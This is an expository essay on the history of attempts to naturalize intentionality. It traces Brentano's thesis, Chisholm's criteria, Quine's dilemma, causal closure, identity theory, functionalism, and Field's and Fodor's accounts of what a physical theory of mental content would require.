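# Naturalizing Intentionality: The Attempt to Explain Mental Content in Physical Terms

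## What intentionality is, and why it was taken to show that the mind is not physical (1874 to 1960)

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. Unlike stones, thoughts have this property. A belief that it is rainy today is about today's weather, and a desire for a mosquito to go away is directed at the mosquito and at its going away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* begins with cases like these and adds memories, regrets, imaginings and perceptions.

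Anyone who thinks that people are wholly physical has to account for intentionality. This is hard because physics describes things in terms of mass, charge and motion, and none of these looks like one thing being about another. Some philosophers concluded that minds are not physical. From the 1970s, many others tried to naturalize intentionality, that is, to specify the conditions under which a state is about one thing and not another without using mental or semantic terms. They were answering an older argument that took its modern form between 1874, when Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna, revived a medieval term for the property, and 1960, when the American logician W. V. Quine drew a dilemma from it.

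### Some vocabulary

The word "intentionality" misleads English speakers because it suggests intending to do something. An intention to catch a train is only one of many kinds of mental state that have intentionality. A belief has just as much of it, though it involves no plan to do anything. The root is the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets.

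A second term easily confused with intentionality is *intensionality*, with an s, which is a property of words and sentences. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals, so they have the same extension, but they differ in meaning, or intension. Roughly, a sentence is intensional if replacing an expression in it with another that applies to the same things can change the sentence from true to false. Reports of belief are often intensional, and in the 1950s some philosophers hoped to use intensionality to define intentionality.

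Most of the states in question have two parts, a content and an attitude to that content. Suppose Kate thinks that she will win the lottery and also wants to win it. Her thought and her desire have the same content, that she wins, but thinking and wanting are different attitudes to it. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Explaining what makes a state a belief rather than a desire would not by itself explain why it is about a lottery.

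Beliefs and desires also relate to the world in opposite ways. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a customer who fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. The two lists may match word for word. But if the customer's list differs from the basket, the customer has put the wrong things in the basket, whereas if the detective's list differs, the detective has written the wrong things down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle built on the example and distinguished two directions of fit. Beliefs and perceptions have a mind-to-world direction, so they are mistaken when they fail to match the facts. Desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction, and a desire that nothing in the world matches is merely unsatisfied. A theory of content has to cover both kinds of state, and the second is difficult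 for anyone who hopes to find a state's content in its causes, since what a person wants has often not happened yet.

### How thinking differs from kicking

Kicking is an ordinary relation, so nobody can kick what does not exist. But people often think of, worship and look for things that do not exist. The Greeks worshipped Zeus, and Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) shows that hunting differs from kicking even when the things hunted are real. In its examples, Ctesias is hunting unicorns, which do not exist, and Ernest is hunting lions, which do. It does not follow that there is a particular lion Ernest is hunting, whereas if he had kicked a lion, there would have to be one that he kicked.

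Whether someone kicked a thing also does not depend on how the thing is described. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister, then Chirac kicked the French prime minister. Belief does not work this way. The logician Gottlob Frege made this point in 1892 with two ancient names for the planet Venus, Hesperus and Phosphorus. A woman who sees the planet may believe that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, if she takes the second name to belong to another planet. She thinks of the planet under one description and not the other, though both describe the same planet.

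The third difference is error. Suppose a man sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. Light bounces off the fox, cells in his retina respond, and activity spreads through his brain. None of these physical events is incorrect, but his belief is false. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. Later theorists had more trouble with it than with the other two features, because any physical relation they proposed as the basis of aboutness had to determine what a thought is about even when the thinker is wrong.

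The oldest candidate for such a relation is resemblance, which treats a thought as a sort of picture. It fails for a reason that William of Ockham raised in the Middle Ages. A picture of a man walking up a hill equally resembles a man walking backwards down it. A picture of Gandhi resembles everyone who looks like him, but a thought about Gandhi is not about his lookalikes.

Even a true belief about a real person is puzzling when we ask where it is. Suppose Ava believes that Jospin is a socialist, though she has never met him. Her belief is a state of her, located where she is, yet it would not be the same belief unless it were about Jospin, who may be in another country or long dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty as reconciling the local character of such states with their relational character.

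### Brentano's thesis

Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wrote that every mental phenomenon has what the medieval scholastics called the intentional inexistence of an object, so in judgment we affirm or deny something, in love we love something, and in desire we desire something. He added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." "Inexistence" may mean that the object exists *in* the mind or that it need not exist, and scholars still disagree over which he meant, or whether he meant both. Later writers usually use "Brentano's thesis" to mean that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are intentional.

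Brentano later changed his mind about what this directedness is. According to *Intentional Objects, Pretence, and the Quasi-Relational Nature of Mental Phenomena* (2013), he held in 1874 that to think of something is to stand in a relation to an item within the mind, but he repudiated this view in the 1911 edition. He argued there that if one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both must exist, whereas when someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. For example, a person who correctly denies that there are unicorns is thinking of unicorns, and the denial is correct because there are none. Brentano concluded that mental reference is perhaps not a relation but something "quasi-relational".

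His student Alexius Meinong took the opposite course and kept the relation by admitting objects that do not exist, such as a golden mountain. Bertrand Russell found such objects intolerable, and most analytic philosophers have sided with him, as the later Brentano in effect did. Physicalists therefore don't have to fit golden mountains into nature. But they must still explain what about a person makes a thought one of a golden mountain rather than a silver one, and they can no longer point to the object to explain it.

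*Intentionality and Dualism* (Tortoreto, 2022) describes Brentano's outlook as thoroughly dualistic and his criterion as a way of separating the mental from the physical altogether. This fits the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, which presents him as a committed metaphysician with a theistic worldview who drew on Descartes as well as Aristotle. But his 1874 thesis does not by itself establish dualism. His examples of physical phenomena are things like a colour someone sees, a chord someone hears, or warmth and cold as someone feels them, not brains or nerve cells. A heard chord is not about anything, but the state of the hearer's brain still might be. Getting from the thesis to dualism requires a further premise, that what is true of sensed colours is true of matter in general, and it was mostly Brentano's readers who supplied it.

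Critics challenged both parts of Brentano's thesis that all and only mental phenomena are intentional. Against "all", Richard Rorty complained that pains and beliefs have nothing in common "except our refusal to call them 'physical'". Sentences, maps and signposts are counterexamples to "only", since they are about things but are not mental. The usual reply is that their intentionality is derived from the original intentionality of minds. A noise, for example, is a word only because speakers use it to express what they think. John Hospers compared the meaning of a sentence to moonlight, which would not exist without the sun. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that natural selection produced our own intentionality too. For those who accept the distinction, Brentano's thesis becomes a claim about original intentionality, and the question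 for a physicalist is whether anything non-mental could have it.

### Chisholm turns to sentences

Talk of "inexistence" was never going to persuade philosophers raised on logic. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, proposed to look instead at the sentences in which we report mental states. He reworked the proposal in a paper of 1955–56 and again in a book, and it is the book's version that became standard. Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, gives three marks, any one of which makes a simple sentence intentional:

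1. The sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything answers to it, or that nothing does. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes. "Diogenes sits in his tub" does not, since there must be a tub.
2. The sentence contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes.
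3. Replacing a name or description in the sentence by another for the same thing can turn it from true to false. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

According to the restated thesis, we never need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological, but to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we use for nothing else. The first part allows for loose talk. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" looks intentional, but we can replace it with a sentence about which keys one presses and what appears on the slip. The second part mentions special terms because a psychologist could invent them to avoid intentional sentences. He could say that a man's "perceptual environment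 is deer-inclusive" instead of saying that the man takes something to be a deer. His sentence passes none of the three tests for intentionality, but we can explain the new phrase only by going back to the old one.

To refute the thesis, one would have to define some mental term, without circularity, in words that apply to things without minds. Chisholm examined the definitions that behaviourists and their allies had proposed, and this discussion has held up better than the three marks.

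One strategy was to define belief in terms of language. A. J. Ayer had suggested that to think of unicorns is, among other things, to be disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. This requires an account of what "designate" means. Rudolf Carnap had proposed, in effect, that a word applies for a speaker to whatever the speaker would be willing to ascribe it to. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog. He is willing to call it "Hund", so by this definition his word for dogs applies to the fox. The definition could be changed so that "Hund" applies only to what he is willing to call "Hund" more often than not. But if the only fox Karl has ever met is the one he took for a dog, the changed definition implies that his word "Fuchs" does not apply to foxes. One could say instead that "Hund" applies to whatever Karl *believes* to be a dog, but then the definition of belief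 would be circular. Carnap conceded that "designates" has to be explained by means of "believes". The problem of Karl's fox reappeared in the 1980s, with other animals as examples, as the disjunction problem.

Another strategy was to treat a sign as a substitute for what it signifies. On this view, a bell means food to a dog because it affects the dog as food would. Chisholm asked how similar the effects must be. If *some* shared effect is enough, every stimulus signifies every other, since they all cause neural activity. If the bell must have *all* the effects of food, the dog has to try to eat the bell. If it must have effects that *only* food can have, then only food can be a sign of food. Hans Reichenbach's version for perception faced similar problems. He held that to take something to be a dog is to be in a bodily state that one is in whenever a dog stimulates one's senses. Being alive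 is such a state, so every living person would be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach tightened the formula to include everything physically necessary for that stimulation, but this implied that nobody could see a dog without recognising it.

Chisholm thought expectation offered the best hope of explaining intentionality in physical terms. On this account, someone expects an event if he is in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or its absence would disrupt, with "fulfil" and "disrupt" explained in terms of reinforcement and shock. But the account faces counterexamples, and each repair brings in another mental term. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. If he meets her but takes her for somebody else, nothing fulfils his state, so the account must add that he *perceives* that it is she. If he goes to the bus terminal, believing it to be the railway station,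 the account must add something about what he *believes*. If he doesn't care about meeting her, it must add that he *looks for* her.

Chisholm claimed only modest results for this. He allowed that the case of the dog and its bell might be described in physical terms, and perhaps infants too, and that someone might one day build up an account of human belief from such cases. Until then, he presumed that Brentano was right. That seems a roughly fair estimate of what he had shown. Behaviourist definitions fail because what a person does depends on many beliefs and desires at once, so no single belief or desire has its own characteristic behaviour. But the definitions he tested all use the subject's stimuli, responses and bodily states at the time. He tested no theory that appealed to a creature's evolutionary history, or to the dependence of one possible cause on another, because nobody had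 yet proposed one.

The three marks have fared worse. A common complaint is that "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" lacks the second mark, because it implies that Cicero did denounce him, although knowing is surely intentional. This is not decisive, since Chisholm brought knowledge in under the third mark, and Tom may well not know that *Tully* (the same man) denounced Catiline. Plain seeing is a harder case. Anyone who saw the French writer Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, because they were the same man, and there had to be a man there to see. Either seeing a man is not intentional, or some reports of intentional states have none of the marks.

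Some sentences that have nothing to do with minds also have all three marks. Ciecierski (2016), in *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality*, gives the example "It is contingent that the fourth son of Socrates is born in Sparta", where "contingent" means neither necessary nor impossible. Socrates had no fourth son, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that he had one or that anyone was born in Sparta. Sentences of this form also fail the substitution test. Statements of natural law raise a similar doubt about the third mark.

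Chisholm knew that his criteria had counterexamples. Jaegwon Kim, a junior colleague at Brown University in the early 1960s, remembered seminars in which Chisholm wrote a new definition on the blackboard each week and asked the participants to refute it, which they usually did. In his last attempt, a prefix such as "Smith believes that" is intentional if attaching it to a sentence always produces something that could be true and could be false. Ciecierski points out that this test excludes knowledge, because "Smith knows that two and two make five" could not be true. Intensional reports do not correspond exactly to intentional states. This does not affect the example of Jones and his aunt, because the circularity in the definitions does not depend on having a grammatical test for which words are mental.

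### Thought first or language first

Chisholm had assumed that words get their meaning from thoughts. Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, thought that we understand the meaning of thoughts through the meaning of words. The two debated this in letters that they published in 1958. In a sentence that David Rosenthal quotes from the letters, Chisholm wrote that "thoughts would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities", and he held that nothing would be intentional without intentional thoughts.

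Sellars accepted that people think before they speak and that thoughts cause speech. According to Marras (2020), in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, the disagreement is about how we come to understand what it is for a thought to be about something. Sellars told a story about imaginary ancestors who can talk about public objects and about what their words mean, but have no notion of inner episodes. One of them, whom Sellars calls Jones, wonders why his fellows act intelligently even when silent. He supposes that something like speech goes on inside them and normally leads to speech. On this account, the concept of a thought is the concept of an inner episode modelled on an utterance, and a thought's aboutness is modelled on the meaning of words.

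Sellars held that meaning is not itself a relation between words and things, so on his view this does not just push the problem back a step. To say that the German word "und" means *and* is to classify it as doing the job in German that "and" does in English. As Tortoreto explains the view, "means" is a specialised form of "is", and "is" does not name a relation. A word's job is set by the rules that speakers follow in moving from what they see to what they say, from one statement to another, and from statements to action. If that is so, it was a mistake to look for a relation that can hold even to things that do not exist, and the failure to find one in nature is no evidence that the mind is non-physical.

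Common sense favors Chisholm, since people often think without speaking, and Rosenthal defends the view that thinking is both earlier than speech and more basic. But Sellars could grant most of that, because his claim was about the order in which we form the concepts of thought and speech. The more serious objection, from Gauker (2026), is that Sellars never makes clear what the rule-governed moves are, or supplies any basis for evaluating them. A physicalist who follows Sellars has to explain what makes a use of "dog" correct instead of what makes a state be about dogs, and it is not obvious that this is easier. A quarter of a century later, Chisholm (1984) no longer treated the dispute as something that either side could prove. He wrote that one should explain thought by language or language by thought, depending on which gives the simpler conceptual scheme.

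### Quine's dilemma, and the argument for dualism

Quine took up the thesis in section 45 of *Word and Object* (1960). As Simpson notes in *Brentano y Quine*, he discussed Chisholm's version about vocabulary, not Brentano's original claim about mental events. He thought that version correct, writing that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary" by explaining its terms in other terms. His reason went beyond Chisholm's. When we quote a man's words directly, we report a physical event, much as we might report a bird call, but to say what he believes, we imagine ourselves in his place and say what would come naturally to us there. We do the same for a mouse. Quine saw no strict standard for doing this well. He connected this with his own claim that rival translations of what a speaker says can fit all of his behaviour equally well.

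Quine wrote that one can respond to Chisholm's result in two ways. Either intentional idioms are indispensable and there has to be a science of intention independent of physics and the study of behaviour, or the idioms are baseless and a science of intention is empty. He chose the second, though he regarded saying things like "she thinks it will rain" as practically indispensable and did not ask anyone to stop. He meant that a description of what really exists would mention bodies and their behaviour but not beliefs.

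The choice is less forced than he made it look. In *Three Contrasts in Quine on Modality* (2010) Girle objects that one can accept a science of the intentional without accepting Brentano's account of its subject matter, and that Quine throws the baby out with the bathwater. Quine's two options exhaust the field only if whatever resists translation into physical vocabulary must be either non-physical or unreal. Setting out the argument from intentionality to dualism in steps brings that assumption into view, as the third premise:

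1. People have beliefs and desires, and these states really are about things.
2. No account in purely physical terms, free of mental and semantic words, can say what makes a state be about one thing and not another.
3. If there can be no such account, then the physical facts do not fix what people's states are about.
4. Therefore people have properties that are neither physical nor fixed by physical facts.

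The conclusion is dualism, at least about properties. Chisholm accepted most of this conclusion. According to the dissertation *Chisholm on Intentionality* (1982), he held throughout his writings that intentionality grounds an ontological distinction between the mental and the physical, not merely a distinction between two ways of talking.

Quine accepted the second premise but rejected the first. The eliminativists later did the same, denying outright that there are beliefs and desires. Dennett drops the word "really" and holds that treating something as having beliefs is a useful way of predicting what it will do.

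Others reject the third premise. Our inability to translate one vocabulary into another may be a fact only about vocabularies. Nobody can define "erosion" in the language of particle physics, but nobody concludes that erosion is anything more than what the particles do. Donald Davidson came to hold a similar view about the mind, that physical facts fix the mental ones though no definitions or strict laws connect them. Sellars also rejects the premise, but because he thinks talk of meaning doesn't describe a relation at all. This reply is weak in that it leaves the connection between the physical and the mental unexplained, whereas with erosion we can at least see, step by step, how water and grit wear down a rock.

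The philosophers who set out to naturalize intentionality accepted the first premise and attacked the second. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, had already begun this work, but they mainly explained the attitude, which is what makes a state a belief or a desire. To explain content, philosophers had to state, in physical or biological terms, the conditions that make Karl's word "Hund" apply to dogs even when he says it of a fox.

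## How physicalists answered dualism and why content was left unexplained (1956 to 1987)

Physicalists had a general reason, based on causation rather than intentionality, for thinking that the argument from intentionality to dualism must go wrong somewhere. When Kate decides to raise her arm and it goes up, her decision seems to have a physical effect, and physics seems to leave no room for non-physical causes of physical effects.

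### The argument from causal closure

The British philosopher David Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, gives a careful version of the argument. Applied to Kate, it runs as follows:

1. Mental events have physical effects. Kate's decision makes her arm rise.
2. Every physical effect has a complete physical cause. Earlier physical events, together with physical laws, fix whether it happens, or at least how likely it is. Here the cause is the firing of nerve cells in Kate's brain and whatever led up to it.
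3. The arm does not have two independent causes. If a man is shot at the very moment lightning strikes him, either the bullet or the lightning would have killed him without the other. But Kate's arm would not have gone up anyway if she had decided nothing.
4. Therefore her decision is not something separate from the physical cause.

The second premise is the causal closure, or completeness, of physics. As Jaegwon Kim puts it (quoted in Gabbani 2013), one can trace the causes of a physical event as far as one likes without leaving the physical domain. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* lists philosophers who have used an argument of this kind, from David Lewis in 1966 to Kim in 2005.

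Closure alone does not imply that everything is physical. As *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* points out, a non-physical realm could still exist and operate independently of the physical one. So the argument also needs the premise that minds affect bodies, which some dualists reject. Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain produces mental states that have no effects. Their position is consistent, but Papineau thinks it is hard to accept because it implies that his thirst never causes him to go to the fridge for a beer.

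Other dualists reject closure. Descartes believed that physical law fixes the total quantity of motion, meaning mass times speed, but not the direction in which things move, so the mind could steer particles in the brain without breaking any law. But momentum has a direction and is conserved, so the mind could not do this without breaking a law. It is harder to say what "physics" means in the premise, since today's physics is probably incomplete and nobody knows what a finished physics will contain. Papineau starts from plain cases such as a falling stone or the moving matter in an arm, and counts as physical whatever a full explanation of them requires. His substantive claim is that this explanation will not require mental categories. If it did, he remarks, physicists could look for anomalies in people's heads instead of building particle accelerators. According to *Papineau on the Rise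 of Physicalism*, he later argued that physicalism became dominant in the middle of the twentieth century because the evidence for closure became overwhelming only then, though he offered parts of this history as speculation.

The argument applies to beliefs as well as decisions. If Kate's belief that the nine o'clock train goes to Paris makes her walk to the station, the belief is physical or wholly fixed by physical facts. But we still do not know what makes it a belief about Paris. The argument gives physicalists a reason to reject the dualist's conclusion, but it does not show which of the dualist's premises is false.

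### The identity theory

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that logic alone could rule out an identity between mind and brain. They pointed out that people can describe their pains while knowing nothing about their brains, and that we can say without contradiction that a man is in pain but nothing is going on in his head. U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), replied that this argument confuses two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is a definition, while "his table is an old packing case" tells us what the table is made of, which we have to find out by looking. "Table" and "packing case" are unconnected in meaning, but nobody infers that there are two objects in the room. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" used "is" in the same way as the sentence about the table, and that it was a reasonable scientific hypothesis.

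He also asked what justifies claiming such an identity, since correlation is not enough. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, but a high tide is not a phase of the moon. We identify lightning with a motion of electric charges because the theory of electricity explains why someone looking at the sky would see a flash. By the same standard, a brain process is an experience if it explains what people report when they have the experience.

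The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended the thesis mainly by appeal to Occam's razor. Science was coming to describe organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, with sensations as the one exception. If sensations were something extra, there would have to be basic laws connecting them to arrangements of billions of neurons, and no other basic law is like that. Smart found this unbelievable, but admitted that he was making "largely a confession of faith". He insisted on strict identity, meaning that a sensation is a brain process, just as a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge and not something that accompanies it.

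Both men were writing about sensations such as pains and after-images. Place thought there could be "little doubt" that an analysis in terms of dispositions to behave was right for believing, wanting and intending. So the identity theory began by leaving the clearest cases of intentionality to the behaviourists, whose definitions Chisholm was criticising in the same years.

Place's argument nevertheless weakened Chisholm's case. If Place is right about lightning, two expressions can refer to the same thing even if neither defines the other. A physicalist could therefore accept all of Chisholm's counterexamples and still hold that beliefs are brain states. But the physicalist could not meet Place's own standard of explanation. Moving electric charges explain the flash of lightning, but nobody could point to a feature of the brain that explained why a belief was about Paris.

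### Functionalism

The claim that *kinds* of mental state are identical to kinds of brain state is also very demanding. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that the identity theorist must find a physical state shared by every creature in pain, whether human or octopus, and by no creature that is not in pain. Papineau makes the same point using the example of worrying about the future. People who worry about the future probably share no arrangement of molecules, and a patient with silicon replacements for damaged brain tissue could presumably worry about it too.

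Functionalists avoided the difficulty by defining mental states by their causes and effects. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature try to escape whatever injured it. Lewis used this idea in 1966 to argue for physicalism. He defined a mental state as whatever state fills a certain causal role. If physics is complete, physical states fill all such roles, so mental states are physical states. David Armstrong reached a similar view in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). Lewis and Armstrong identified human pain with the brain state that fills the role, while Putnam identified pain with having some state that fills the role, a property that a human and an octopus can share.

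Functionalists could also account for beliefs and desires, where behaviourists had failed, because they included the connections among such states in the definitions. Lewis showed how to avoid circularity by writing down the everyday generalizations about the mind and replacing each mental word with a variable. A simplified version is, "There are states *x* and *y* such that injury causes *x*, and *x* together with *y* causes a person to take an aspirin." This sentence contains no mental words, so we can use it to define pain as *x* and the belief that aspirin helps as *y*.

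Papineau uses an imagined case to raise a puzzle about reduction. Suppose that eating nothing but reheated brussels sprouts inflamed everyone's knees, but through a virus in one person, uric acid in the next and worn cartilage in a third. Nobody would accept this as a coincidence. Yet functionalists say that different physical states in different people all make them reach for an ice-cream. In gases, the common effect has a common physical basis: samples at the same temperature have the same mean kinetic energy, which allows physicists to reduce the gas laws to mechanics. Papineau concludes that where there is no common basis, some process of selection must have picked out the various states *because* they have the same effect. He thinks evolution and learning have done this with minds.

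Causal roles still do not settle what a belief is about. Kate wants to be in Paris, believes that the nine o'clock train goes there, and boards it. We use "Paris" twice in predicting this, but the prediction would be the same if we wrote "Lyon" both times, because it needs only a common term linking the desire to the belief. Papineau argues more generally that functionalists identify beliefs by their contents but can treat these as labels for positions in a causal network, and that any other labels with the same structure would serve, provided that they led to the same predictions of behaviour.

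Extending the causal network to include things outside the body does not solve the problem. As in the case of Karl and the fox, only some causes and effects matter to content, and the network does not show which. A belief cannot simply be about whatever causes it, since a plastic ice-cream can cause the belief that there is an ice-cream in front of one. Nor can a desire simply be for whatever it brings about, since acting on a desire has many consequences that nobody wanted.

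John McDowell suggested that the puzzle arises only for people who picture beliefs as items inside the head. If having a belief already involves things outside the head, there is no gap between mind and world to explain. Papineau replies that being married and being popular also involve things outside the head, but neither state represents anything. That seems right, because even if McDowell has described beliefs correctly, he has not explained why they represent things when marriage and popularity do not.

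### Field's debt, and symbols that need meanings

In *Mental Representation* (1978), the American philosopher Hartry Field specified what physicalists still had to explain. On a common view, believing is a relation between a person and a proposition, something true or false that several people can believe. *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* notes that the philosophers who hold this view disagree about what propositions are but agree that they are abstract. Field argued that physicalists who accept the view must explain the relation in physical terms, because treating it as basic would mean accepting a fundamental fact that is not part of physics. He called this Brentano's problem.

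Field was asking which physical facts pair Kate's brain with the proposition that Paris is large, rather than with the proposition that Lyon is large. The abstractness of propositions does not by itself create the problem. A two-metre rod is related to the number two, which is also abstract, and nobody thinks that rods are partly non-physical. We can say which physical facts pair the rod with that number, since it is as long as two one-metre rods laid end to end.

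A physicalist might try to avoid the problem by denying that belief is a relation and treating "believes that Paris is large" as a single unbreakable predicate, in which "Paris" occurs much as "ear" occurs in "earth". But there is no limit to what people can believe, and on this view each belief would need its own physical account. The view also wouldn't explain why believing that Paris is large and believing that Paris is old have anything in common.

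Field preferred to divide the relation into two parts. If we write "believes\*" for a relation between a person and a sentence-like structure in that person's brain, the proposal is:

*X believes that p if and only if there is an inner sentence S such that X believes\* S, and S means that p.*

Functionalists could hope to explain believing\*, which is a matter of how the brain stores and uses the inner sentence. Explaining what the sentence means was harder. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to work out the conditions under which whole sentences are true from what their parts refer to, so a physicalist might need to explain only what makes a limited stock of inner words refer to things. But Field had argued in an earlier paper, from 1972, that a list of words and their referents would not be enough. He compared it to "defining" valence by listing the number for each element. Nobody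 would accept that list as a reduction of valence to physics without an explanation, in terms of atomic structure, of why each element had its number.

In psychology, the computational theory of mind created the same need for an explanation of content. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that thinking is the manipulation of inner symbols, as in a computer. This would explain how a physical process can also be reasoning. A machine can go from "P and Q" to "P" because of the symbols' shapes, and the step never leads from truth to falsehood. But the machine would make the same step whatever "P" meant. With an ordinary computer, the programmer or user decides what the symbols stand for. Nobody does this for the brain, and if someone did, we would have to explain that person's thoughts too. *Has content been naturalized?* therefore asks what makes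 a mental symbol represent a cow or a shoe.

### What would count as naturalizing content

Fodor wrote down the general form of an answer in 1984. In a passage that Stephen Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, quote, he asked for at least something of this form:

*R represents S if and only if C,*

where the condition C contains no intentional or semantic expressions. R might be a state of Kate's brain and S the city of Paris. "R is the state Kate uses to think about S" would be true but useless, because "think about" is one of the expressions C must avoid.

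This leaves open how strong the "if and only if" should be. Stich and Laurence suspected that most people in the field had no clear idea, and they distinguished several things it could mean. On one reading, C is a *definition* that gives the meaning of "represents", and we test it by asking what we would say about imaginary cases, as Chisholm did with Jones and his aunt. Fodor probably didn't want a definition, since he thought that definitions almost always fail. Philosophers have no agreed definition of "knowledge" or "cause", and he didn't expect them to do better with "paint" or "pig".

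Alternatively, C could state a *discovered identity*, as when chemists found that water is H2O. On the account Putnam popularized, nothing could be water without being H2O, though nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word "water". Such a theory needs scientific support, but it need not fit our intuitions about representation, just as chemistry need not fit people's false ideas about water.

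*Supervenience* is a weaker requirement than either. Content supervenes on the physical facts if there can be no difference in content without some physical difference. Everyone who believes that Paris is large need not share any one physical property. But the strength of the claim depends on what "can" means. An epiphenomenalist may agree that, given the actual laws linking brains to minds, physically identical people will be mentally alike. Papineau therefore argues that physicalism requires something stronger, that a mental difference without a physical one is impossible whatever the laws are.

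It also matters which physical facts we include. In 1975 Putnam described a planet just like Earth except that its lakes contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. In Papineau's telling, Carl on Earth wants a glass of H2O, while his physical duplicate Lrac wants a glass of XYZ. If that is right, content does not supervene on the brain alone, a view called externalism. This is compatible with physicalism, because the two planets differ physically. Stich and Laurence compare an original Picasso with an atom-for-atom copy. The two differ only in their histories, and both are equally physical.

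A discovered identity would imply supervenience, but supervenience would not supply condition C, because it means only that the physical facts fix the content and doesn't explain how. Paul Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, thinks this is why a believer in supervenience needs a theory of content. Without one, we would have to accept, with no idea why, that a certain configuration of molecules necessarily goes with believing that Lully was a better composer than Purcell.

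By 1987 Fodor was asking only for sufficient conditions, not necessary and sufficient ones, so C no longer had to cover every case of representation. Taken literally, this demand is too easy to meet. Stich and Laurence observe that if R is Fodor's most recent utterance of "Meaning Holism is a crazy doctrine", then R is about meaning holism, and that is a sufficient condition. Like the list of valences, it fails because it lacks an explanation, in this case of why the utterance is about meaning holism.

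Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) contains the best-known statement of the project: "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Fodor supposed that physicists' finished catalogue of the basic properties of things might include spin, charm and charge, but would not include aboutness. He concluded that intentional properties can be real only if they are identical with, or perhaps supervene on, properties that are neither intentional nor semantic.

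Boghossian objects that this begs the question by assuming that a property is real only if it is in the physicists' catalogue or supervenes on properties that are. We cannot learn that beliefs supervene on the physical just by thinking about the concept of a belief. The objection is fair to the passage, which offers little argument. But the argument from causal closure gives a reason of the kind Boghossian asks for, at least for anyone who thinks that beliefs move bodies. It would not persuade someone who thought that being about Paris was a real property of a belief but played no part in what the belief caused.

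### Why they wanted it

One motive for explaining intentionality in physical terms was to complete the reply to dualism. Identity theorists had set intentionality aside, and functionalists had only partly explained it, so dualists could still cite it against physicalism. In 1981 Fred Dretske, one of the main developers of the theories that followed, described an aim that fits this motive. He wanted to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

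In the same year Paul Churchland argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one. He complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and that its talk of content does not connect with the growing body of physical and biological science. A successful condition C would answer the last of these complaints but not the other two. Churchland thought neuroscience might replace the theory, as chemistry replaced alchemy. One difficulty for eliminativism, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is how to explain artifacts, which are physical objects that exist only because somebody had certain beliefs and desires.

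Dretske also wanted reasons to be causes. If beliefs and desires are not causally relevant to behaviour, he wrote, he would "fail to see why it would be worth having them". Identifying each belief with a brain state is not enough to make its content causally relevant. In Dretske's example, a soprano's singing may shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words has nothing to do with the shattering. A belief about Paris could likewise cause an action through its electrical properties, and its being about Paris could make no difference. Dretske therefore needed a theory on which content affects what people do, and a bare statement of supervenience would not provide one.

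In a review of Fodor's *Psychosemantics*, Dennett (1988) noted that many who agreed on little else shared Quine's doubt that talk of belief and desire could straightforwardly become science. Fodor did not share this doubt. According to *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991), he set out to show that there could be a respectable scientific psychology whose states can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly obey the generalizations of common-sense psychology. A theory of content was only one part of this project.

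The Stanford Encyclopedia presents the project as a way to avoid choosing between Brentano's thesis and a physicalist view of what exists, and several texts support this reading. Field named his problem after Brentano. In 1969 Dennett described the task as showing that there is no "unbridgeable gulf between the mental and the physical". In 1993 Papineau introduced mental representation as a topic that people think raises difficulties for physicalism.

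In much of the writing of the 1980s, however, failure to naturalize content threatens to lead to irrealism. Fodor wrote that the deepest motivation for intentional irrealism was the intuition that "the intentional can't be naturalized". He said that the collapse of common-sense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", and that he meant his book to "mitigate the panic". Stich and Laurence guessed that the threat of irrealism was the dominant worry in Fodor's work and elsewhere in the field. Fodor enjoyed exaggeration, but others shared the worry. Stephen Schiffer had written in 1982 that we should not say there are any semantic or psychological facts unless we are prepared to say that physical facts completely determine them.

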